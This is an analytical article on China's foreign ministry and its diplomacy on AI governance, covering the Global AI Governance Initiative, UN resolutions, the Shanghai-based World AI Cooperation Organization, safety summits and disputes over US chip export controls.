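# China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and its diplomacy on AI governance

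## The ministry, its place in Beijing and the principles it promotes

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts the country's relations with other governments and international organisations. Artificial intelligence (AI) has been a regular part of that work since about 2020. The ministry's diplomats present China's positions on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, treaties and institutions through which states try to steer the technology and limit its harms. They draft texts for the United Nations, hold talks on AI with other governments and negotiate on autonomous weapons. Much of their effort is directed at developing countries, which China and many of those countries call the Global South. They recruit these states to bodies that China founds, most recently the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026.

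Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models, and many of the Chinese ones are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. As the London think tank Chatham House argued in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), Beijing's bid to lead on AI governance would gain little support without models that people abroad want to use.

The central text of China's diplomacy on AI governance is the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that President Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023. The foreign ministry promotes it abroad, but other agencies hold most of the powers China would need to carry it out.

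### Who does what in Beijing

In its *Main Responsibilities of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, the ministry lists 19 duties, including handling China's affairs at the UN, negotiating arms control agreements, concluding treaties, and advising the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council (China's cabinet) on foreign policy. The list does not include regulating AI. The closest item allows the ministry to coordinate with other departments, and make suggestions to the leadership, on foreign trade, science and technology, and several other subjects.

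The Cyberspace Administration of China writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, mapped China's AI bureaucracy in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the US and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to begin an AI dialogue. The Cyberspace Administration has regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and companies must register models with it and test them before release. For most of the past five years it focused mainly on political content. In roughly the last two, it has also focused on AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents. It also serves as the office of a party commission on cyberspace chaired by Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi.

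The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across the government. According to Sheehan, the leadership gave it this job after ChatGPT appeared but never announced the decision, and outsiders cannot tell how well the arrangement works. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the top leadership on the long-term development of the science, and one of its vice-ministers represented China at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and co-signs regulations. The Ministry of Commerce is responsible for export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad.

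The party has its own body for diplomacy, the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, and according to Sheehan, such commissions hold more real political power than the ministries. The commission and the ministry overlap in personnel. Wang Yi was already running the commission's office when he returned as foreign minister in July 2023. Sheehan warns that outsiders' accounts of jurisdiction and influence in this system are partly informed speculation.

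The Department of Arms Control is mainly responsible for AI within China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry lists the department's functions as arms control, disarmament, non-proliferation, export control, and global and regional security. Its director-general, Sun Xiaobo, is also the ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs. That title was in use by October 2025, when Sun opened a training workshop that the ministry described in *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025). Capacity-building means helping poorer countries build, use and regulate AI, such as by providing training, computing power, data and open models. Wang Lei holds a parallel post as Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs.

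The arms control department's work on AI extends beyond military uses. The ministry has posted seven position documents under *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, dated from November 2022 to September 2025. Only one, a submission to the UN in April 2025, is about military uses, and the rest deal with ethics, development, capacity-building and general governance. A second unit, which the ministry describes in *The Department of International Organizations and Conferences*, handles multilateral diplomacy on political, human rights and social questions. Regional departments are also involved, and the one for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation to the AI dialogue with the United States in 2024.

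The ministry usually leads the Chinese side in formal talks and brings domestic agencies with it. Sun co-chaired a session with British officials in May 2025, and the ministry's report, *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists attendees from the planning commission, the science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration. The same four agencies joined the 2024 talks with the Americans, along with the party's foreign affairs commission. However, the ministry is not guaranteed to lead. Sheehan thought the most likely senior figure for the 2026 dialogue was He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles economic relations with Washington.

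The split also shows when journalists ask the ministry about risk. In September 2026 one asked its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about calls from American technology leaders to slow AI down. His answer, reported by the state news agency Xinhua in *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), relied on a new AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 that the "relevant authorities" had released the day before. Foreign diplomats who want to know how China will test a model, or whether it will let one leave the country, need to ask agencies that the foreign ministry does not run.

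### From data security to AI ethics

The ministry developed much of its approach for data before applying it to AI. Wang Yi proposed the Global Data Security Initiative at a seminar on 8 September 2020, according to the ministry's *The Chinese Side Proposes a Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020). Many observers saw it as a reply to the Clean Network, the first Trump administration's programme to keep Chinese technology out of the internet's infrastructure, according to *China’s ‘Global Data Security Initiative’* (2022) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

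The ministry's *Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020) sets out eight points. States should keep supply chains open and should not steal important data from other countries' critical infrastructure. They should oppose mass surveillance of other states and should not require their companies to bring home data collected abroad. Companies should obey the law wherever they operate and build no backdoors into their products. With several of these points, the ministry was answering American accusations against Chinese firms, and as written they restrict China as much as any other state. Enforcement is weak because the initiative includes no inspection or complaint procedure, so a government that distrusted Chinese equipment in 2020 had no new way to check it.

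Xi adapted his case for the initiative to his audience. At the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a largely authoritarian security grouping, he presented it as a matter of peace and order in cyberspace. At the G20 eleven days later, he emphasised the digital economy. DigiChina counted Russia, Pakistan, Tanzania, Ecuador, the Arab League and the countries of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, among the supporters. Much of that support consists of polite remarks in Chinese summaries of meetings. The Arab League went further and agreed a joint data security initiative with China in March 2021, but DigiChina found that China's campaigning slowed noticeably that year.

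In November 2021 China joined the other members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, in adopting the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. A Chinese scientist, Zeng Yi, had sat on the expert group that prepared the first draft. The Recommendation is voluntary and based on human rights, and it calls on governments not to use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It gave Beijing a global text on AI ethics that it had agreed to while the United States was outside UNESCO. It also committed China, at least politically, to the language of human rights, which China seldom chooses for itself. China's Global AI Governance Initiative never uses the phrase "human rights" and refers instead to "rights and interests".

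A year later, on 16 November 2022, China's ambassador for disarmament, Li Song, submitted the country's own ethics paper to a Geneva meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons (Xinhua, 2022). China had issued a position paper on military AI through the same diplomatic channel in 2021, but the new one dealt mostly with civilian AI. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) calls on states to plan for worst cases, sort AI systems into tiers by risk, and make developers keep AI under human control at all times. It also says developers should avoid the "premature use" of technologies that might do serious harm.

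These points on control and risk were the paper's main addition to the 2020 principles. The paper also called on governments to oppose "exclusive groups" and the malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development. The United States had imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips to China the month before. Zeng's *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (2022) defended the paper as a call for global consensus built on mutual respect.

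### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Cyberspace Administration then published the text in Chinese and English. Within weeks, one of its officials, Gao Lin, proposed using the initiative as a guiding framework for technical standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, sent the text to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* for circulation as a General Assembly document.

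The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), as published by the ministry, has eleven operative paragraphs and is not binding. It contains no deadlines, budget or procedure for checking compliance. Who would have to change their behaviour varies a good deal from clause to clause.

Sovereignty is near the top of the list of principles. Anyone supplying AI products to another country should respect its sovereignty and "strictly abide by" its laws, and nobody should use AI to spread disinformation or interfere in another state's internal affairs. The rule for suppliers places a real duty on Chinese exporters. The Chinese version that the Shanghai Development and Reform Commission posted as *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023) goes further, with a commitment to accept the host country's legal jurisdiction that is missing from the ministry's English version. The rule against disinformation and interference serves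 Beijing's interest in controlling information at home. Here the Chinese version condemns using "technological advantages" in AI for manipulation, which more clearly targets whoever leads in the technology. Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, suggests in *China’s Pivot on Global AI* (2026) that a Chinese language model might censor content about the right to protest wherever it is deployed. A host government could object to that as foreign interference, or might welcome it.

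Most of the geopolitical content is in the paragraph on equality. It says that every state should have the same right to build and use AI, whatever its size, power or "social system". China opposes "drawing ideological lines", forming exclusive groups to obstruct others, and disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The paragraph names no country, but its demands apply almost entirely to the United States and its partners, and Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before Xi spoke. Read literally, the demands would also cover China's own restrictions on goods that the industry needs, such as rare earths, and Beijing has not offered to lift those restrictions.

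In the same paragraph China calls for AI to be available to the public "under open-source terms". This commitment could become hard for China to keep, though for some years it was easy because Chinese laboratories gained users by giving models away. Downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models had reached nearly a billion by August 2026. That month, Chatham House relayed a *Financial Times* report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights. Stopping these downloads would breach the clause.

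Under the clause on testing, states should build an assessment system "based on AI risk levels", and developers should make their systems more explainable and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". China already had a form of compulsory testing, so the clause requires little new machinery at home. The harder requirement is to test for dangers other than forbidden speech. Chatham House interprets "human control" in the Chinese context as control by party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. That is certainly part of the meaning, but the 2022 paper places the duty on developers, alongside algorithm security and traceability, and the phrase there also has an ordinary engineering meaning.

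Further paragraphs cover privacy, discrimination and ethics review. They would bind the Chinese state in its own use of AI as much as any foreign company, but each government would judge its own compliance, because another clause requires "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". The text also calls for decisions by consensus, which protects China and every other state from rules they dislike.

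The last paragraph calls for developing countries to have more representation and voice in AI governance, and to receive assistance to close the gap. The call for representation and voice is directed mainly at Western-led bodies, but China would have to pay for assistance if it is serious about providing it. China also supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", but the paragraph doesn't specify the institution's powers or whether it could inspect a Chinese laboratory.

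On launch day the ministry published a shorter version, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The spokesperson kept the objection to exclusive groups, the risk-based testing, the aid and the UN institution, but left out open source and the duty to obey host countries' laws.

The initiative is related to four others that Xi has launched, listed here in the order given in *Conflicting views* (Khodachek and Leksyutina, 2026): the Global Development Initiative, the Global Security Initiative, the Global Civilization Initiative and, on 1 September 2025, the Global Governance Initiative. The Chinese government's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023) addresses AI in item 15 of 20 and proposes an "international mechanism with broad participation", eight months before the wording about a UN institution. The Global Governance Initiative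 is broader still, and its principles include sovereign equality and multilateralism. It has also given China another venue for its AI diplomacy. At a UN conference in July 2026, according to Semafor's *Token diplomacy*, Chinese officials and executives used a meeting of the Group of Friends of Global Governance to pitch open-source AI to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere.

### Three readings of the strategy

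The ministry says China wants a fair order with the UN at its centre. Sun Xiaobo set out this position in full in Xi'an in August 2026, in *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (2026). He said that the UN is the most representative body there is, that all countries should share equally in decisions, and that a few states and companies must not monopolise AI resources. The best argument for taking this at face value is that the grievance is real. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes existing Western-led bodies as admitting members by shared values and concentrating on rights and safety, which leaves governments that put development first with few bodies to join. It is also normal for a large country to want a say in rules before they are settled. In *China's Approach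 to International AI Governance* (2025), Heng Wang, a law professor in Singapore, contrasts the present effort with China's entry into the World Trade Organization, when it had to adapt to rules that others had written.

Critics see these principles as a way for China to win votes and loosen American controls. Their case is strongest on chips, where the principles match China's needs almost exactly. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, in The Strategist, an Australian security journal, quotes the law professor Henry Gao as saying that China wants access to foreign models, chips and research "because that is what it needs at this stage". Basu expects Beijing to form a preliminary consensus inside the World AI Cooperation Organization and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN, spreading a state-centred view of technology in the process. Audrye Wong, in *China's AI Governance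 Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026), adds a commercial motive, since countries that set standards can give their own companies an edge. The US government acts on a similar view. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from CSIS, notes that the US AI Action Plan has a heading on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

The critics have been less sure that the strategy works. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing proposed, but two months later 29 governments signed up to one. Basu also observed that many of these countries take Chinese products and training while still seeing value in human rights safeguards, and that observation has held up better.

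A third group sees both real concern about safety and a bid for status. Sheehan argued in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that safety had risen among Beijing's priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition. The best evidence comes from outside the foreign ministry. In September 2025 China's leading AI standards body released a second version of its safety framework. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer found that the framework showed growing concern about loss of control over AI and abuse of open-source models. Diplomats trying only to sell Chinese AI abroad would be unlikely to warn about the abuse of open-source models. Standards committees are now turning the framework into technical standards.

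Status and safety can also motivate the same decision. In 2024 foreign specialists told China that it would need an AI safety institute even to be considered for a new international network of them. According to Sheehan, some Chinese experts who cared about the risks then began pressing the government to form one, and it responded by creating an association of existing organisations, though it remains unclear how much independent power the association has. Some Chinese scientists give much stronger warnings about AI than their government does. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, cites Zeng Yi telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. The spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave a more guarded reply in September 2026, which according to Xinhua called for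 safeguards to stop AI getting out of control but expressed no support for slowing it down.

Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies writes in the institute's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that the new organisation may give China a standing group of supporters for its UN positions, and may also make Chinese models safer if it encourages stricter testing.

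A Chinese vote for a UN resolution on aid to developing countries fits all three accounts, so it does little to show which is right, and actions that require China to give something up are better evidence.

| Conduct to watch | If the ministry's account is right | If the critics are right | If the mixed reading is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign access to Chinese models | China keeps releases open even when its models lead | China closes them once openness stops winning users | China restricts particular models and gives specific safety reasons |
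| Rules that would bind China | China accepts outside checks and applies its trade principles to its own export controls | China backs broad principles, refuses checks and keeps its own controls | China accepts narrow measures on testing and loss of control that do not slow its companies |
| Bodies that China founds | Other members share control, and China pays for what it promised | Recruitment runs ahead of projects, and members' votes move towards China's | China pays for some useful work and also seeks a seat in Western-led bodies that treat it as an equal |
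| Safety work at home | Domestic rules keep pace with promises made abroad | Regulators go on testing mainly for political content | Testing for extreme risks grows even when no foreign audience is watching |

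## Work at the United Nations and the new organisation in Shanghai

Between 2023 and 2026, Chinese diplomats argued that poorer countries should get help with AI and a larger say in how the world governs it. They first made this proposal in statements at the UN, then put it into a General Assembly resolution, gathered a group of supporting states around it, and finally founded an organisation by treaty. China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026), a commentary in state media, describes much the same sequence and presents it as a vision becoming an institution. In the process, China also gained more control over the agenda and over who took part.

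### Two resolutions in the General Assembly

The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, proposed five principles: ethics first, safety and control, fairness, openness, and peaceful use. He wanted people to keep the ability to halt an AI system at a critical moment. He also accused unnamed developed countries of forming exclusive clubs to hold back other countries' technology. Most of these points reappeared three months later in the Global AI Governance Initiative.

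The Security Council adopted no text that day, and China was never likely to get one there, because the Council has only 15 members and the United States can veto its resolutions. The General Assembly was more promising for China, since every state has one vote and developing countries are the majority.

On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted an American draft resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored the resolution, and that it calls for protection of human rights throughout the life of an AI system. China's own draft, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, followed on 1 July 2024 with more than 140 co-sponsors. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, and neither is binding.

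The American text is mainly about how governments and companies should build and use AI, with help for developing countries as one part. China's text is mainly about the gap between rich and poor countries. It encourages states to share knowledge, train people and transfer technology on mutually agreed terms, and it gives the UN system a central role in this work. Both resolutions cover only civilian AI. China's creates no fund and requires no country to pay a set amount, so most governments could support it at no cost. Many countries backed both resolutions, so the larger number of co-sponsors for China's is weak evidence of which approach they preferred.

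To get consensus, China accepted language in the resolution on human rights and trustworthy AI that American diplomats had negotiated for, although it had left the phrase "human rights" out of its own initiative the year before. In return, China kept a milder form of its complaint about export controls. The resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which the United States could accept because the clause does not mention any country or chip. Two years later, very similar wording appeared in the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

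### What China promised and what it has delivered

Foreign minister Wang Yi presented the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All in New York on 25 September 2024, at a meeting that China hosted with Zambia. The plan covers digital infrastructure, training, data, safety and the use of AI in industry, and it lists ten actions for China to take. Most are open-ended, such as exchanges between research institutions, but one sets a target of ten training courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025.

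That December China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. Representatives of more than 80 countries attended its first meeting. A group of friends is an informal caucus of UN missions. It has no budget and takes no binding decisions, but its chairs can call meetings, circulate drafts and find out early which governments will support a proposal. Zambia's role as co-chair made the group harder to dismiss as a Chinese project. Zambia later became a founding member of the organisation in Shanghai.

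The workshops are the easiest part of the plan to check. The foreign ministry held another at Peking University from 7 to 12 September 2026, with participants from 37 countries, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). Assistant foreign minister Liu Bin told them that capacity-building should help developing countries acquire the means to develop AI themselves, and that a few countries and companies must not monopolise the resources. The week of discussions and site visits was long enough for officials to learn how Chinese agencies regulate AI and to meet each other, but much too short to train engineers.

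China released a progress report on the plan in October 2026, at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. When a journalist asked about the report, the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, talked about digital sovereignty and every country's right to basic AI capabilities of its own, but gave no figures for people trained or AI systems in use (Xinhua, *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation*, 2026). Counts of workshops and attending countries show that China has kept up the activity, but they don't establish whether a health ministry now runs a diagnostic tool it could not run before, or whether a regulator has hired anyone who can test a model.

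Xi Jinping added larger promises in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Caixin Global, China will provide 5,000 training places over five years, set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and deploy its Mazu weather-warning system in 30 countries. The training places come to 1,000 a year, or seven or eight for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, if China divided them equally among those members. The weather system's results are easier to measure, because national forecasters can record whether warnings arrive earlier and are accurate.

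Many recipients are asking for computing power instead. Moses Jeres, a counsellor at Zambia's UN mission, said on 31 July 2026 that it remained the "binding constraint" for most African countries, according to China Daily (2026). He called the undertakings made in Shanghai on access to computing "of real consequence". Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, had also asked at the conference for access to computing power and advanced models. Caixin Global's list of Xi's pledges does not specify an amount of computing power. US export controls have left China itself short of advanced chips, so computing power would be the hardest part of the programme for it to provide.

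### China in the UN's own AI bodies

Meanwhile, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a 39-member advisory body on AI in October 2023. Its members served in a personal capacity, and two were Chinese scholars, Zeng Yi and the legal specialist Zhang Linghan. The body's final report, in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a network for capacity-building and a global fund, but did not recommend an international AI agency.

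Governments took up the first two ideas in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. In August 2025 the Assembly settled how the panel and the dialogue would work. Mills reports that the panel has 40 experts, who began a three-year term on 12 February 2026. The United States voted against their appointment and China voted in favour.

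The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July 2026. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Reuters, the United States argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality. The two countries' views on regulation were closer than these rival positions suggest. Three weeks later, China's next ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, also warned that too much regulation stifles innovation, though he added that leaving companies entirely free would expose societies to danger.

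China has supported these bodies at every stage, and they require little of it. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is a forum for discussion. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, notes that neither can produce binding law and that no talks on a treaty to regulate AI are under way at the UN. The proposed global fund would be a harder test of China's support, because China could not decide alone how to use any money it paid in. Guterres said in Shanghai that the UN would soon propose a specific plan for the fund.

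### From the Shanghai conference to a treaty

The World AI Conference began in 2018 as an annual technology fair, and China has gradually built a diplomatic meeting around it. In July 2024, three days after the General Assembly adopted China's resolution, the conference issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. The declaration supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and called for a greater voice for developing countries, but it did not create an institution.

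At a conference on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. China also released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the conference. The plan covers infrastructure, open-source development, data, standards and safety, and supports the UN's panel and dialogue. According to Outlook Business's *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said that any willing government could join the organisation and that it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines. Xi presented the proposal to the leaders of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, on 1 November 2025. It was the first time he had raised it at such a summit, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation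 Organization* (2026).

For nearly a year no other country publicly said it would join. Then on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, with Wang Yi signing for China. Xi opened the conference in person the next day. He said that AI must stay under human control, objected to stretching the idea of national security to put one country's safety before everyone else's, and warned against a "new historical injustice in AI". The meeting's outcome documents included two more action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics, according to China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The event was also a trade fair, where buyers announced intended purchases worth about $3 billion.

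### Support from other groupings

Between these conferences, China looked for support in groups where it already had partners. Most of the results were statements:

- **BRICS**, a group of large emerging economies, issued a leaders' statement on AI governance in July 2025 that put the UN at the centre.
- **The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation** agreed a leaders' statement on AI that encourages investment through its members' banks, on a voluntary basis, and proposes a network of dialogue partners, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.
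- **The Forum on China-Africa Cooperation** included AI in its action plan for 2025 to 2027.
- **Russia** joined China in a statement in May 2024 that opposed the use of technological monopolies to obstruct other countries' AI, and the two governments agreed to hold regular consultations.
- **The G20** heard Xi say in November 2024 that AI should not be a game for rich countries. China also launched an open science initiative there with Brazil, South Africa and the African Union.
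- **APEC** gave Xi an audience for the new organisation in 2025 but did not adopt it as a project of its own.

None of these groups created a body with powers over AI, but they helped make China's wording familiar. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's leaders agreed to coordinate "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards". Xi used almost the same list at APEC, and it also appears among the functions of the World AI Cooperation Organization. By July 2026, many of the governments signing in Shanghai had already accepted this language elsewhere.

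### Members, powers and money

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the other six sent their ambassadors or, in Vietnam's case, the diplomat temporarily running its embassy in Beijing, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total reached 38 by mid-August, ChinaTechNews reported in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). American officials were at the time drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps.

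SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, Kenya, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. No G7 or European Union country is on the list, and the only European countries besides Russia are Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. India is absent, although every other member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation has signed. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which belong to BRICS, are also absent, as are Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Thailand is not on the list either, although its prime minister spoke at the opening of the Shanghai conference.

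SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's land and people. Their actual share of the world's population is about two-fifths, and China alone accounts for more than 40 per cent of the group's people.

The agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI. According to Magliveras, its functions are to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, to cooperate on capacity-building and research, to encourage open-source development, and to align national strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also meant to promote convergence with the UN's work. Magliveras suggests it might one day produce binding rules. None of the listed functions gives it the power to inspect a laboratory or penalise a member, even if a Chinese company were training a dangerous model.

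A Council of all members makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. A quorum is two-thirds of the members. The Council tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. China therefore has no veto under these rules.

A few members could make the early decisions, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Two of the three members would then be a quorum. If only two voted, both would have to agree, since two-thirds of two votes rounds up to two, although Magliveras calculates that a single vote could carry a decision. China and one partner could therefore approve the first financial regulations and admit new members before most of the signatories had a vote.

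Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the payment classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, and the Council may take account of a country's level of development. The organisation can also earn money from projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals, if the Council agrees and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund a body that coordinates standards for the company's own products. The first budget, and China's share of it, will be better evidence of who controls the organisation than the voting rules are.

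China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, Xinhua reported. Three days later, also according to Xinhua, Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify it and would keep working to bring the organisation into operation. The agreement still needed two more ratifications at that point, and by early December there was no public sign that it had come into force.

### Inside or outside the UN

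The Global AI Governance Initiative had backed talks within the UN on creating an institution to govern AI. Less than three years later, China founded one outside the UN system. The foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

China can defend the change by pointing out that the UN discussions led to a panel and a dialogue, neither of which can run training programmes or share models. It can also point out that a separate treaty is a normal way to start an international body. The World Health Organization, for example, has its own constitution and joined the UN system through a later agreement with the UN. The new organisation could seek a similar agreement.

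The dates weaken the first defence. Li Qiang proposed the organisation a month before the General Assembly settled the terms of the panel and the dialogue, so China did not wait to see what they could do. A UN agency would have required years of negotiation with the United States and Europe over its purpose, its budget and probably human rights. By working outside the UN, China could write a draft, choose the host city and start with the countries willing to sign.

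Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, told CEIAS that China uses the phrase "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership. He thinks the organisation can matter without replacing the UN. It can train officials and make Chinese approaches seem normal, and its members can then promote those approaches in more influential forums. Veronika Blablová is more doubtful that the organisation offers much that is new. So far, she sees it mostly as a way to group projects China already runs with individual countries.

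At a briefing for UN missions on 31 July 2026, Fu Cong responded to the charge that the new organisation would compete with the UN. He said it would complement the UN's work through training, technical cooperation and policy dialogue, and called the UN "the main channel and the main platform" for governing AI. Guterres had attended the signing, which gave the ministry useful publicity and made it harder to describe the new body as hostile to the UN. In Shanghai he also praised China's open-source models, but warned that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that every nation needs a seat at the table. His technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, stated the UN's condition at the July briefing: different initiatives should complement each other, and the UN should remain "the inclusive home for AI governance".

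## Safety summits, chip controls and talks with the United States

Chinese diplomats could write the first draft at the UN and in Shanghai, but not at the AI summits that Britain began in 2023. Their position is weaker still in talks with the United States, whose export rules determine which advanced chips Chinese companies may buy.

### Four summits and a statement with France

Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, two weeks after Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation and repeated the initiative's point that all countries have an equal right to AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The declaration acknowledges that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day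 a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release. Official Chinese accounts emphasised that the delegation had promoted Xi's initiative.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met online without China. Chinese officials joined the ministers' session the next day, but China did not sign the ministers' statement, in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out when a model's risks become severe. Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, signed a separate set of commitments in Seoul. It promised to define thresholds for severe risk for its own models, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them.

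China sent a much more senior figure, Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, to the Paris summit in February 2025. The foreign ministry announced that he would attend as Xi's special representative. China signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech there against working with authoritarian governments on technology. China looked more cooperative than the United States and gave up little by signing, because the statement was voluntary and barely covered extreme risks.

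The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, fell in the week of the Lunar New Year. China and the United States both endorsed its declaration, which was again voluntary and was largely about spreading the benefits of AI.

China therefore backed the main declaration at three of the four summits and stayed outside the more specific work on testing and risk thresholds. The evidence that China was avoiding this work is mixed. The governments at Bletchley chose their own partners for the testing agreement, but China attended the Seoul summit and could have signed, which gives critics a stronger case.

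France gave China a friendlier route into these meetings. During Xi's state visit to Paris in May 2024, the two governments issued a joint statement on AI and global governance, in which they recognised the technology's benefits and risks and supported a role for the UN. China agreed to take part in the Paris summit and its preparation, and invited France to the World AI Conference that July. Neither side committed to a particular test or limit in the statement, but it showed that China could agree a text on AI with a G7 country when that country did not make chips or human rights the main subject. Nine months later, the two governments took the same side when countries split at the Paris summit.

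### Are export controls bad governance?

The foreign ministry treats American export controls as both a trade dispute and a failure of AI governance. Based on the initiative's principle of equal rights, it argues that no government should decide alone how much computing power others get. Controls also divide companies and researchers into rival camps, which makes it harder to agree on common safety rules. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, foreign minister Wang Yi said that fairness between China and the United States meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he added that the two countries should use their respective strengths on AI "rather than guard against each other".

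American officials have openly sought that kind of advantage. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The ministry's argument is strongest where the American rules affect countries other than China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to about 120 countries while exempting 18 close partners. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply, but governments in Africa and Latin America had already seen that Washington could limit their access to computing power without consulting them.

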